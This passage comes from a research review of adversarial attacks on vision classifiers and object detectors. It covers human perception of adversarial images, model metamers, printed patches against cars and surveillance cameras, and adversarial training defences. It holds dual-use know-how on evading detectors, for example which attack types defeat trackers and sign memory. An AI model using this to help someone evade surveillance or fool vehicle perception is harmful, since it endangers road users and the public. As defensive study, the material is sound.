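The finding fits the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations contain real evidence for the wrong class, because random noise would not make an omelette look more like a cat to people. But people's biases on individual images correlated only weakly with a network's (0.13 to 0.29).

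Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from a convolutional network with those from a transformer. People more often thought the transformer's pictures resembled the target class. Its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and it classified images by shape rather than texture somewhat more often (46.9% compared with 41.7%). This gives slight further support for the role of shape, although the correlation between edge strength and people's choices was only 0.16.

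### Looking like a bagel without being one

A cloud can look like a dog, or a snakeskin shoe like a snake, without anyone mistaking one for the other. Zhou and Firestone argue that people have separate concepts for looking like something and looking to be that thing. A classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list, so its answer can't express that distinction. On this view, people and networks may respond to some of the same resemblances, and the network's strange answer may arise partly because the list has no better option.

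Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess the machine's answer. In the first of eight experiments, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that a network had confidently given labels such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". For each pattern, they chose between the network's label and a random label from the other patterns, and they picked the network's label 74% of the time. When the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel", people still tended to prefer its first choice for 71% of the images.

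Two of the later experiments used attacks closer to those on detectors. In one, people saw 22 photographs, each with a small computed patch in the corner that made a network mislabel the picture, such as by calling a subway train a milk can. People preferred the network's label to a random one for all 22. In the other, they saw 106 computer-generated objects with adversarial textures, such as an orange that a network classified as a power drill. People preferred the network's label for 78% of them.

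These percentages overstate the agreement. An image counts in full if people chose the network's label even slightly more often than chance, so "all 22 images" does not mean that most people were right about each image. In both experiments, people also saw example photographs of the two possible answers. Someone who has just seen five pictures of milk cans only has to decide whether the patch looks more like those than like something else.

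*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, a critical follow-up by Dujmović and colleagues (2020), found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly across people and images. People seemed to be making educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour and on the short list of possible answers. The researchers ran five experiments that varied the images, the available answers and the method of attack. When they controlled these factors, agreement fell to near chance. Even when several networks confidently gave an image the same label, people seldom agreed with it.

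Zhou and Firestone concede that most participants probably didn't recognise the objects and would have struggled without the list of labels. Their results show that people can often work out a machine's mistake once they know the options, which could help someone who checks a detector's output. But the results are much weaker evidence of shared perception than the omelette experiment, where people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question they were asked.

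Neither set of experiments tested whether knowledge of surfaces protects people. Veerabadran and colleagues list it among several plausible differences between people and ordinary classifiers. The classifiers have at best an indirect representation of the three-dimensional scene, they learn from still photographs rather than by moving around, and they learn only to name things. They also cite studies in which networks became harder to fool when researchers gave them a representation of depth, several tasks to learn, or feedback connections. Those studies show what can help a network, but people might owe their resistance to something else.

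### Images that match only for the network

The reverse of an adversarial example is possible too: a picture can become unrecognisable to people while the network responds to it as before.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) produced such pictures systematically. They recorded a network's activity at one stage while it processed a photograph, for example of a dog. Then they adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. Every later stage then responded in nearly the same way, so the network also called the new picture a dog. The researchers call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different colours that look identical to people.

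If a network ignored only the differences that people ignore, people would recognise the dog in every metamer. Feather and colleagues showed metamers from ten standard vision networks to groups of 21 or 22 people, who chose from 16 categories for each picture. People could recognise metamers from the early stages, but their accuracy fell almost to chance for the last stages, where many of the pictures looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results.

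The search started from noise, as it did when Salvatore and colleagues measured the sets of images that networks classify confidently. Noise-like pictures are therefore not typical of everything the network treats as a dog, since the original photograph also produces exactly the activity that the search tried to match. Still, a single unrecognisable match shows that the network is insensitive to a difference that people notice.

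Texture doesn't seem to explain the mismatch. Feather and colleagues repeated the test on networks trained on the photographs that Geirhos and colleagues had repainted, and people found these networks' metamers just as hard to recognise. Other networks often failed to recognise a network's metamers too, and their failures closely matched people's. Each network therefore seems to have its own blind spots, beyond any that come from the task or the training images.

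### Do robust networks classify images more as people do?

Several experiments suggest that robust networks, most of them trained on adversarial examples, are closer to human vision than standard networks are. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised the metamers of all five adversarially trained vision networks better than those of standard ones. Training on random noise of the same size did not have this effect. People still could not reliably recognise the metamers from the networks' late stages, even with adversarial training.

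More robust networks didn't necessarily have more recognisable metamers, though. Across 26 networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust, and people recognised the metamers of one much better than those of the other. Adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but apparently not because it makes networks more robust.

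Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) found similarly mixed results with a different method in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*. They searched for pictures that differed as much as possible from an original at a chosen stage of a network, while keeping the network's response to a class such as "cup". They used an image generator to restrict the search to fairly natural-looking pictures, which avoids some of the problems of starting from noise. Twenty-five people then categorized the pictures, choosing from 12 options.

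People recognised the pictures from the robust network better than those from the standard one at every stage. The advantage was greatest when the pictures differed from the original in their raw pixels, and smaller when they differed at deeper stages, where the changes involved things like pose. So robust training seems to make a network more like people mainly in how it handles simple changes.

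Both studies tested whether people could recognise pictures derived from a network. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested instead whether robust networks give the same answers as people. They took four highly ranked robust classifiers and used an image generator to find pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. One network might call a picture a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Sixty people each chose between the two labels for 168 of the 1,008 pictures, with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture.

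On pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, each network matched a person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The majority answer of the other participants matched the same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The figures are near 50% partly because of the experiment's design. The two networks gave opposite answers to every picture, so a person who agreed with one had to disagree with the other. Each network also appeared in the same number of pictures, so the average for all four had to be 50%. The experiment could still have shown that one network was clearly closer to people than the others, but it did not. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network whose predictions matched people's choices scored about 86% to 88% on such pictures.

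The fairer comparison uses networks that had no part in making the pictures. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four networks on pictures made with the other three, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. They also tested 17 other robust classifiers on all the pictures, and agreement ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%. All of these results are above chance but well below the agreement between people. On average, two people agreed 81.3% of the time, while a person and one of the 17 networks agreed 67.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 agreed with people no more often than the others did.

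These pictures are hard cases, selected because robust networks disagree about them, so the gap on ordinary photographs may be smaller. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary difficulties, such as blur and low contrast. They used existing data from 65 levels of distortion, with four people at each level. They grouped the levels by how much they lowered human accuracy, to compare mistakes on images that people found about equally hard.

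For mild distortions, two people were more likely to fail on the same images than a person and a network were. On a stricter measure, which also requires the same wrong label, several networks agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other. Models trained on both pictures and text agreed with people most consistently. The paper is unclear about the rest of the ranking. In its abstract, convolutional networks rank ahead of transformers for mild distortions and behind them for severe ones, but in its introduction the order is reversed. Xu and colleagues did not test adversarial patterns or detectors.

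The findings on robust networks are compatible given how these networks are trained. Training penalises a network for changing its answer on images that differ slightly from a training photograph, but it doesn't directly control the answer on images that differ more, such as those Reznik and colleagues made. Such a network can ignore small perturbations, as people do, and still differ from people in how it separates lions from race cars.

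The training also doesn't teach a network when to stop recognising something. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large, visible changes to tiny photographs while keeping the network's answer fixed. At the largest change, the network still classified every picture correctly, with nearly full confidence. People identified 85% of the original pictures correctly but only about 8% of the altered ones, for which they usually answered "cannot tell". An adversarially trained network kept its answer as consistently as a standard one.

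Borji had only five participants, and the 8% is one correct answer out of 12 judgements. Equally strong random noise made the pictures about as hard for people to read as the pattern did, but the pattern preserved something that this particular network could use. Borji also tried a small transformer on the pictures, assuming it would rely more on shape, but it recovered the original label less often than another convolutional network did.

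### Changes that a size limit allows

Robustness tests usually assume that changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 can't alter what people see, so they count any change in the network's answer as a mistake. This assumption is reasonable in most cases, but not all.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes two pictures for which the assumption seems to fail. Fort attacked a classifier that combines its answers at several resolutions, staying within the limit of 8/255. The attack changed the classifier's answer from "house" to "road" for one picture and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other. When Fort showed these pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of classes, most people gave the same wrong answers as the classifier. This was a demonstration with only two pictures, not a controlled experiment,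 and Fort gives no count of the answers.

Elsayed and colleagues noticed something similar in a photograph of a cat that already looked a little like a dog. A change of eight brightness steps made it look more dog-like to them, even when they looked for a long time. They left this picture out of their experiment. Small changes may affect people most when a picture is near the border between two classes. On those pictures, a test that counts every changed answer as a mistake will slightly overstate how often the network is wrong.

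Patches have no such limit, so researchers need another reason to assume that people's answers stay the same. For a patterned shirt, they can rely on common sense, because a clear view of the head, arms and legs leaves little doubt that someone is wearing it. The assumption is probably safe when the wearer is standing in the open in good light. It is less certain when a guard is glancing at a wall of small, grainy screens, and might have little more time for each figure than the participants in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment had for each picture.

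## Do these patterns work outside the laboratory?

Some printed patterns fool detectors through a real camera, but usually over a narrower range of conditions than digital tests suggest. In a digital test, a program pastes the pattern into a photograph exactly as computed. The printer, lighting, camera and video encoding all alter a printed pattern before it reaches the detector.

Printers can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show, so a printed pattern may lose some of its contrast. When the camera is twice as far away, a patch covers a quarter as many pixels and loses detail. A patch turned 60° from the camera appears half as wide. Folds in cloth hide parts of a pattern and distort others. Coloured light shifts the colours, movement smears them, and video compression discards fine detail that viewers rarely miss. Any of these changes can spoil the match between the pattern and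 the features the network responds to, even if a person or a stop sign remains easy to recognise.

### The dispute of 2017

The early debate was about whether these patterns would fool a detector when the camera was moving. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a car's camera films a stop sign from many distances and angles. They expected a perturbation to work only over a small range of distances, so the detector would still identify the sign correctly in most frames.

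In one test, researchers altered 100 photographs of stop signs to hide the signs from YOLO, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. The prints were much smaller than real signs, so these distances correspond to a few metres from a real sign on the road.

| Printed picture | Signs detected at 0.5 m | Signs detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
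| Altered, one-step method | 57% | 29% |
| Altered, iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| Altered, search for a smaller change | 34% | 33% |

At 1.5 metres, YOLO found the altered signs about as often as the unaltered ones. But Lu and colleagues had computed each perturbation on a single digital picture, without averaging over viewing conditions. In another part of their experiment, perturbations that they had computed on a traffic-sign classifier cut YOLO's detection rate at that distance from 30% to 7%, and did less damage up close. They attributed this to the coarser patterns, which remain recognisable from further away. That part used only 30 signs, so the drop was from about nine signs to two, but it suggests that distance stops some patterns from working and not others. Lu and colleagues were more cautious than their title suggests, and left open whether someone could make a pattern that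 works in most viewing conditions.

Later that year, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues presented real stop signs that a classifier misread. (The 2018 version, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, with Eykholt as first author, is better known.) They had cropped the sign from each video frame before giving it to the classifier, whereas a detector has to find the sign in the frame. Lu's team replied that Faster R-CNN reliably detected the same signs.

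By December, the sceptics had also made a stop sign that a detector missed. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) used frames from 22 videos, filmed while approaching stop signs, to compute three patterns meant to work across all the views. All three reliably fooled the detector, Faster R-CNN, when pasted into videos. The researchers then printed the patterns, stuck them on a real stop sign and filmed it while driving past. Two of the printed signs fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, with a much more extreme pattern, went undetected in its video, although Lu and colleagues note that poor contrast with a tree behind it may have helped. The results showed that such objects can exist, but how often they work remained an open question.

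### Coloured lamps and tilted patches

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested how changes in light and position affect printed patches. They set up one indoor scene with a few objects, including a bottle, a cup, a tennis racket and a picture of a person, and printed two patches on ordinary paper. The first, tested on YOLOv3, followed Lee and Kolter's design, which can keep a detector from finding objects the patch doesn't touch. The second, tested on YOLOv5, has to overlap its target. They varied one condition at a time and then imitated most of the changes digitally.

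Coloured light produced the largest mismatch. The printed YOLOv3 patch stopped working when the lamp's hue was set between 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel, roughly blue to magenta. When the researchers shifted the hue of the digital image instead, the patch's effect was disturbed only slightly, and at different hues. They then trained a small network to choose the digital changes in hue, brightness, contrast and saturation that best matched the lamp. In their example, the detector's AP was 40 under the real lamp but only 14 in the digital imitation, so the digital test greatly overstated the patch's effect. This is a single example, and the network was trained on only 23 pictures. Some of the gap may also come from the recolouring itself, because digital changes in hue also made the detector's performance fluctuate.

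When Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure and turned up the light until parts of the image became pure white, the patch stopped working and AP returned to its level without a patch. Dimming the light made little difference, and changing the brightness digitally had no effect on the patch. Cameras normally adjust their exposure automatically, so this failure probably matters most when the light changes suddenly, such as at the end of a tunnel.

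Small tilts could also matter. The patch on the tennis racket cut YOLOv5's confidence from 0.92 to 0.13 when it faced the camera, but the confidence was 0.60 when the patch was tilted 30° one way and 0.77 when it was tilted 30° the other way. The cup remained undetected when its patch was tilted 30° one way, but confidence rose to 0.43 with the opposite tilt. The YOLOv3 patch tolerated rotations of up to about 40° around two axes but failed beyond 20° around the third. It also stopped affecting detection of the racket when it was more than about 400 pixels away.

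The researchers only simulated blur and poor colour reproduction. Heavy blurring removed the patch's effect, but reducing the number of colours in the image did not. They didn't test cloth, movement, weather or different printing materials.

### One patch from thousands of viewpoints

Photographing a patch from every direction takes a lot of work. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) instead reconstructed real places in three dimensions from ordinary photographs. They attached a patch to an object in the reconstruction and could then generate the view from any camera position. The patch shrinks with distance and narrows when seen from the side, as a real one would, so they could measure the range of views in which it works.

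They first checked the method against printed patches in seven scenes, with targets such as a stop sign, a laptop and a binder. They took about 305 photographs per scene and generated matching views from the reconstruction. For comparison, they also used the common shortcut of warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it onto the image. Some of the resulting success rates were:

| Distance and viewing angle | Printed patch | Reconstruction | Pasted patch |
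|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m, 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m, over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| All views | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

The pasted patch was most misleading in close views from the side, where it succeeded 60% of the time and the printed patch almost never did. The reconstruction was much more accurate in those views. Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement between the reconstruction and the printed patches, but that figure is based only on overall averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Beyond 3 metres, the reconstruction overstated the success rate by about 15 to 17 percentage points, so Yuan and Zhang base their main conclusions on closer views. The comparison used an image classifier, so nobody has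 confirmed with printed patches that the reconstructions are equally accurate for detectors.

The researchers computed patches to hide objects from the detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR (a fast transformer model) in 59 scenes centred on a single object and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. Each patch covered about a fifth of its target. They generated 2,457 views per scene and subtracted the share of objects that the detector missed even without a patch.

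The patches worked best near the view for which Yuan and Zhang had computed them, and less well as the camera moved closer, further away or to the side. The effect faded faster in the driving scenes. It also depended on the camera's direction there, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving one way shows less of the patch than moving the other. The changes of view that weakened the patch most differed between the two detectors. In related tests on classifiers, larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at some distances and angles.

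Rolling the camera sideways made little difference, but one of Schack and colleagues' patches was very sensitive to rotation around one axis, so tolerance to rotation seems to vary between patches. Yuan and Zhang computed each patch from a single view and simulated changes to it. A patch based on many real photographs might work over a wider range of views. They didn't vary the light or weather, or test motion blur or printing faults.

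### One missed frame

A camera in a car or on a street records many frames per second, and the system behind it usually includes a program called a tracker, which links the boxes in successive frames that seem to belong to the same object. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, the tracker can estimate their position from earlier frames and keep tracking them.

This memory is short. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, give a typical limit of 3 seconds. At 20 frames per second, that is 60 frames. Suppose a pattern hides a person in 90% of frames, and each frame is an independent chance. The probability of hiding the person in 60 frames in a row is

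0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 0.002

or about 1 in 500. A 90% success rate per frame would then be almost useless against the tracker.

A pattern that works at a certain distance and angle will probably keep working for as long as the person stands still, so misses in successive frames aren't independent. Tracking therefore protects well against scattered misses but poorly against long runs of them. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), a study of attacks on driving systems, found that tracking makes attacks harder but that carefully computed patterns can still succeed.

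### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Commercial cars are a harder test because their makers keep the models secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. Wang and colleagues used four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years to test whether such results hold more widely. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both.

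The researchers recreated three published methods for hiding signs from detectors. RP2, from Eykholt's group, had hidden printed signs from a detector by 2018. The other two, SIB and FTE, date from 2019 and 2022. The researchers computed each pattern once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, hoping it would also work on the cars. They tested each of the 30 combinations of pattern and car three times, driving towards the sign at 5 miles per hour on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

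The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never hid the sign, and the other two hid it in all three runs. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, the one that recognised both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original studies transferred their patterns to other models. Results on research models also poorly predicted which method would work on the cars. FTE had the best original transfer rate, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had the worst rate, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes.

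Three runs are too few to rule out an occasional success, because a pattern that works half the time would still fail all three one time in eight. But 28 failures out of 30 make it very unlikely that these patterns work half the time in general.

Wang and colleagues suspect that one reason is how the cars store signs. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars apparently store a sign's type and position until they have passed it, which is much longer than a tracker would keep it. A pattern meant to hide a sign from such a system therefore has to work during the whole approach, while one meant to make the system detect a sign that isn't there only has to work once.

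For example, suppose the approach consists of m stretches of road, and the pattern succeeds in each stretch with probability x. The probabilities of success over the whole approach are

hiding a sign: xᵐ

inventing a sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If the pattern has a 50% chance of working in each of five stretches, it hides a real sign only 3% of the time but makes the car report a false one 97% of the time. Averaging over single frames would give 50% for both.

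Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to printed stop signs filmed outdoors, using research models instead of cars. Even on the models used to compute the patterns, RP2's success rate at hiding signs fell from 56.8% of frames to 6.6% of approaches, FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%, and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. On six other models, the average for the three methods fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. SIB's patterns for making models detect signs that aren't there did much better, with an estimated success rate of 64.2% on the other models. The researchers didn't test this kind of attack on the four cars, so it is unknown whether real cars are as vulnerable to it.

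The calculation may underestimate how well hiding attacks work, because it treats neighbouring stretches of road as independent and counts a late detection as a complete failure of the attack. RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so the system would report the sign before the car passed it. That warning could still come too late, because a car at 30 miles per hour needs more than 20 metres to stop, including the distance it covers while the driver reacts. The rooftop tests were also slow, which gave the system far more chances to detect the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour.

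Sign memory can't explain all the patterns' failures, because every pattern also failed on the one car without it. The only car that any pattern fooled had sign memory. The simplest explanation for the failures on the car without memory is that the patterns didn't transfer to its model. Poor transfer may explain many of the other failures too, but outsiders can't check this without access to the companies' models.

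### A shirt in Berlin

Koebler (2026) describes trying out a patterned shirt in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, published by the news site 404 Media in September. Koebler stood in front of a camera running a version of YOLO, and the screen showed a green box labelled "PERSON". The artist Simon Weckert then handed Koebler a shirt covered in blurry green and pink shapes. The box disappeared when Koebler held up the shirt and came back when Koebler lowered it. The same thing happened on a second try.

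This shows that holding up the shirt made the difference, but it doesn't show that the pattern was responsible. A shirt held in front of someone also covers much of their body, and Koebler doesn't describe a comparison with a plain or randomly printed shirt. Koebler also doesn't give the YOLO version or say how often the shirt worked at different distances and angles. This was an uncontrolled demonstration on Weckert's own camera, with the same model that Weckert had used to develop the pattern.

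Weckert made the shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station in Berlin. The police haven't said which model those cameras use, and Weckert says he can't be certain the shirt works against them. The poor transfer in the tests on cars supports that caution. Weckert plans a new pattern for each new version of YOLO, which suggests he doesn't expect one design to keep working.

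### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In June 2026, the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Russian forces were painting military trucks with vivid stripes, apparently to confuse the image recognition in Ukrainian drones. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, one like a zebra and one with swirling leaf shapes. Both cover most of the truck, including the wheels.

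Neither report includes evidence that anyone used a detector to compute these designs. The stripes may work just by making the truck look unfamiliar. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that the paint would affect a detector whose training images didn't include such patterns. This is plausible, since Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary photographs rely heavily on texture. But it is an expert's opinion about a system whose training data is not public. Neither report includes a controlled measurement, such as how often a drone detects the same truck with and without the stripes.

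Even if the paint works, its advantage may not last. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told RFE/RL that developers would have to retrain the model on thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint and start the cycle again. Newdick points out that a drone could learn to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The stripes also make the trucks much easier for people to spot, and Ukraine says that a person authorises every drone strike. The paint may not affect an infrared camera at all. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a comment from the British defence institute RUSI, adds that the result depends on how the drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature.

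## Can a detector be trained to resist?

Retraining a drone's detector on photographs of striped trucks, as Humphreys suggested, would prepare it for those stripes but perhaps for nothing else. Adversarial training prepares a detector for a broader range of changes. Throughout training, a program computes new image changes meant to fool the detector in its current state, then adjusts the detector to give the right answer despite them.

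Ordinary training lowers the loss on photographs as they are. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst altered version of each photograph:

choose θ to minimise the average over photographs of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from earlier: finding the perturbation δ that most harms detection in a photograph x. The minimum outside is ordinary training of the parameters θ. Changing the parameters can change which perturbation is worst, so the program has to keep searching as it trains.

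In the earlier linear model, the worst perturbation lowered the score by 4.07, which is 2/255 times the combined size of all 519,168 weights. If the outer step of training set three-quarters of the weights to zero, the worst perturbation could lower the score by only 1.02. But the model would also lose whatever the zeroed weights contributed on clean photographs, so resistance may reduce accuracy.

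### One round of training

Zhang and Wang (2019) worked out such a round for detectors in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*. The program takes 32 photographs with their correct boxes and adds a little random noise to each. It calculates how each pixel affects the class error, moves every pixel value in the direction that raises that error, and trims any value that has gone past the limit. From the same noisy photograph, it makes a second copy that raises the position error instead. It runs the detector on both copies and keeps the one with the higher total loss. It then adjusts the detector's parameters once to lower the loss on the 32 copies it kept, and moves on to the next 32 photographs.

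The inner search takes a lot of computation because each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. With a ten-step search, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. Zhang and Wang limited this by taking a single step for each error.

Another shortcut is to reuse gradients. One backward pass can supply gradients for both the pixels and the parameters, so the program can update the perturbation and the detector together. It shows the detector the same photographs several times in a row, which lets the perturbation build up, and goes through the whole collection fewer times to compensate. The total computation is then close to that of ordinary training. The perturbation is always slightly out of date, because the parameters have changed since the program calculated it. But Li, Chen and Hu (2023) found in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial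 Robustness of Object Detectors* that detectors trained this way were about as robust as ones trained with the full search, which took far longer.

### Several errors and many objects

An attack on a detector can raise at least two errors, one in the object's class and one in its position. Zhang and Wang found that the gradients of these errors differed in size and often in direction, so a pixel change that spoils the label may improve the box. With ordinary training, the one-stage detector SSD had an average precision of 72.1 on clean photographs and 1.5 under an attack on the class error. Training it against the sum of the two errors gave 38.7 and 18.3. Making a separate altered copy of each photograph for each error, and training on the worse of the two, gave 48.0 and 29.1. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) also found that attacking the summed error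 worked poorly in training, and likewise kept only the worse copy.

A photograph also usually contains several objects. If it shows nine people and one dog, the people may account for about 90% of the loss. The perturbation will do little to the dog, and the detector will learn little about recognising dogs under attack. In *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, Chen, Kung and Chen (2021) averaged the loss within each class first, so that the people and the dog would each count for half. They also capped the loss of each object so that no single one dominated.

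Another problem is that a patch's position can reveal where the person is. If every training patch sits in the centre of a person's bounding box, the detector can learn to find the person by finding the patch. It will then do well in training without learning to recognise the person behind the pattern.

### A stronger test of the early methods

Li, Chen and Hu tested these methods again with a more careful attack. Earlier tests had let each step of the attack use up the entire size limit, which makes the search clumsy. They kept the limit at 8/255 but took 20 steps of a quarter of that size. These are their results for Faster R-CNN on 4,952 photographs:

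| Training | AP, clean | AP, attack on class | AP, attack on position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Against the sum of the errors | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 |
| Class-balanced method | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 |
| Against the sum, with a robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

All the methods helped a great deal, but the two elaborate ones were hardly better than simply adding up the errors. Zhang and Wang had found a much larger gap, possibly because they trained their detectors from scratch, while Li, Chen and Hu started from detectors that already worked on clean photographs.

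A third method did much worse in the new tests. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, had noticed that after a few training steps on clean images, the loss on attacked images usually went up, and vice versa. Their detector, RobustDet, therefore has several sets of weights, and a small extra network mixes them according to whether the image looks altered. Its reported AP under the class attack was 41.5, with almost no drop on clean images. Li, Chen and Hu took the published code and parameters, kept the attack's size limit and changed only its step size. AP fell to 0.7, below even the 1.3 of an undefended SSD. The extra network responded only to large changes, so it failed to detect a series of small steps. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still ranks RobustDet above the two earlier methods, apparently based on the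 original figures.

The robust backbone in the last row made the biggest difference. Engineers normally train a backbone to classify a large set of photographs before they build a detector on it. Li, Chen and Hu used a backbone that had been trained adversarially at that stage. They then trained the whole detector adversarially, but changed the backbone at a tenth of the usual rate. At the full rate, AP under the class attack was 21.2 instead of 32.2, which suggests that faster training erased much of the backbone's resistance.

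The rest of the detector seems to matter less. With the same backbone, a two-stage, a one-stage and a transformer detector all had an AP of 25 to 28 under attack on the COCO photographs, with perturbations limited to 4/255. A newer backbone raised all three to about 32. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' finding that perturbations transfer well between detectors that share a backbone.

### Training with patches

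All of these methods train against faint changes to the whole image, which someone standing in front of a camera can't make. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), short for patch-based composite adversarial training, also trains against visible patches.

For about half of the objects in each training photograph, the program marks out a square at a random spot near the middle of the object's box. The random placement is there to stop the detector from using the patch to find the box. The program divides the square into 64 smaller ones, calculates the gradient and keeps the 32 small squares where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels. It changes those strongly and the whole photograph faintly:

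altered photograph = x + M × (strong change) + (faint change)

M is 1 in the chosen squares and 0 everywhere else. The faint change is at most 4/255 per value, and the strong one is at most 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range. A real attacker's patch has no such limit, so the training patches are weaker than real ones.

A single backward pass gives the gradient at every spot in the photograph, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of objects. Earlier patch training for classifiers searched for a good position separately. Repeating that search for each person in a photograph of ten would take ten times as many passes. With a robust backbone and reused gradients, training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for whole-image training alone. Training the transformer detector DN-DETR took 48 hours instead of 32.

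The tests used three adaptive attacks on person detection. AdvPatch is the square pattern that Thys and colleagues developed in 2019. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns for whole outfits. AdvTexture repeats so that it works from many sides, and AdvCaT resembles ordinary camouflage. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested AdvPatch on Inria, a set of pedestrian photographs, and tested the outfits on computer-generated people in front of 130 real backgrounds.

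PBCAT was compared with two kinds of whole-image training and with ten defences that don't use adversarial training. Most of the ten look for suspicious patterns in the image or in the network's features and suppress them. For example, FNC, by Yu and colleagues, caps the lengths of the network's feature vectors.

| Defence on Faster R-CNN | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT | Clean, Inria | Clean, generated |
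|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 96.2 | 86.4 |
| LGS | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 95.9 | 86.4 |
| SAC | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| EPGF | 43.2 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 95.1 | 86.7 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 92.3 | 88.1 |
| FNC | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 96.8 | 81.9 |
| APE | 47.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 96.2 | 81.9 |
| UDF | 19.3 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 69.1 | 84.9 |
| PatchZero | 38.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 96.2 | 79.4 |
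| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 96.1 | 81.1 |
| AD-YOLO | 39.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| Whole-image training, ordinary backbone | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Whole-image training, robust backbone | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 | 95.9 | 92.5 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 | 95.4 | 92.5 |

PBCAT did best against all three attacks. Its results on the outfits are the more impressive, because its training images contained no such textures and none of the ten other defences kept AP above 6. PBCAT lowered AP on clean Inria photographs by 0.8 points and raised it on the generated people.

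The paper's text names SAC as the best of the ten defences against AdvPatch, although Jedi scores higher in the table. The text also ranks whole-image training above all ten. The robust-backbone version of that training does outperform them all against the outfits, but SAC and Jedi both do better against AdvPatch.

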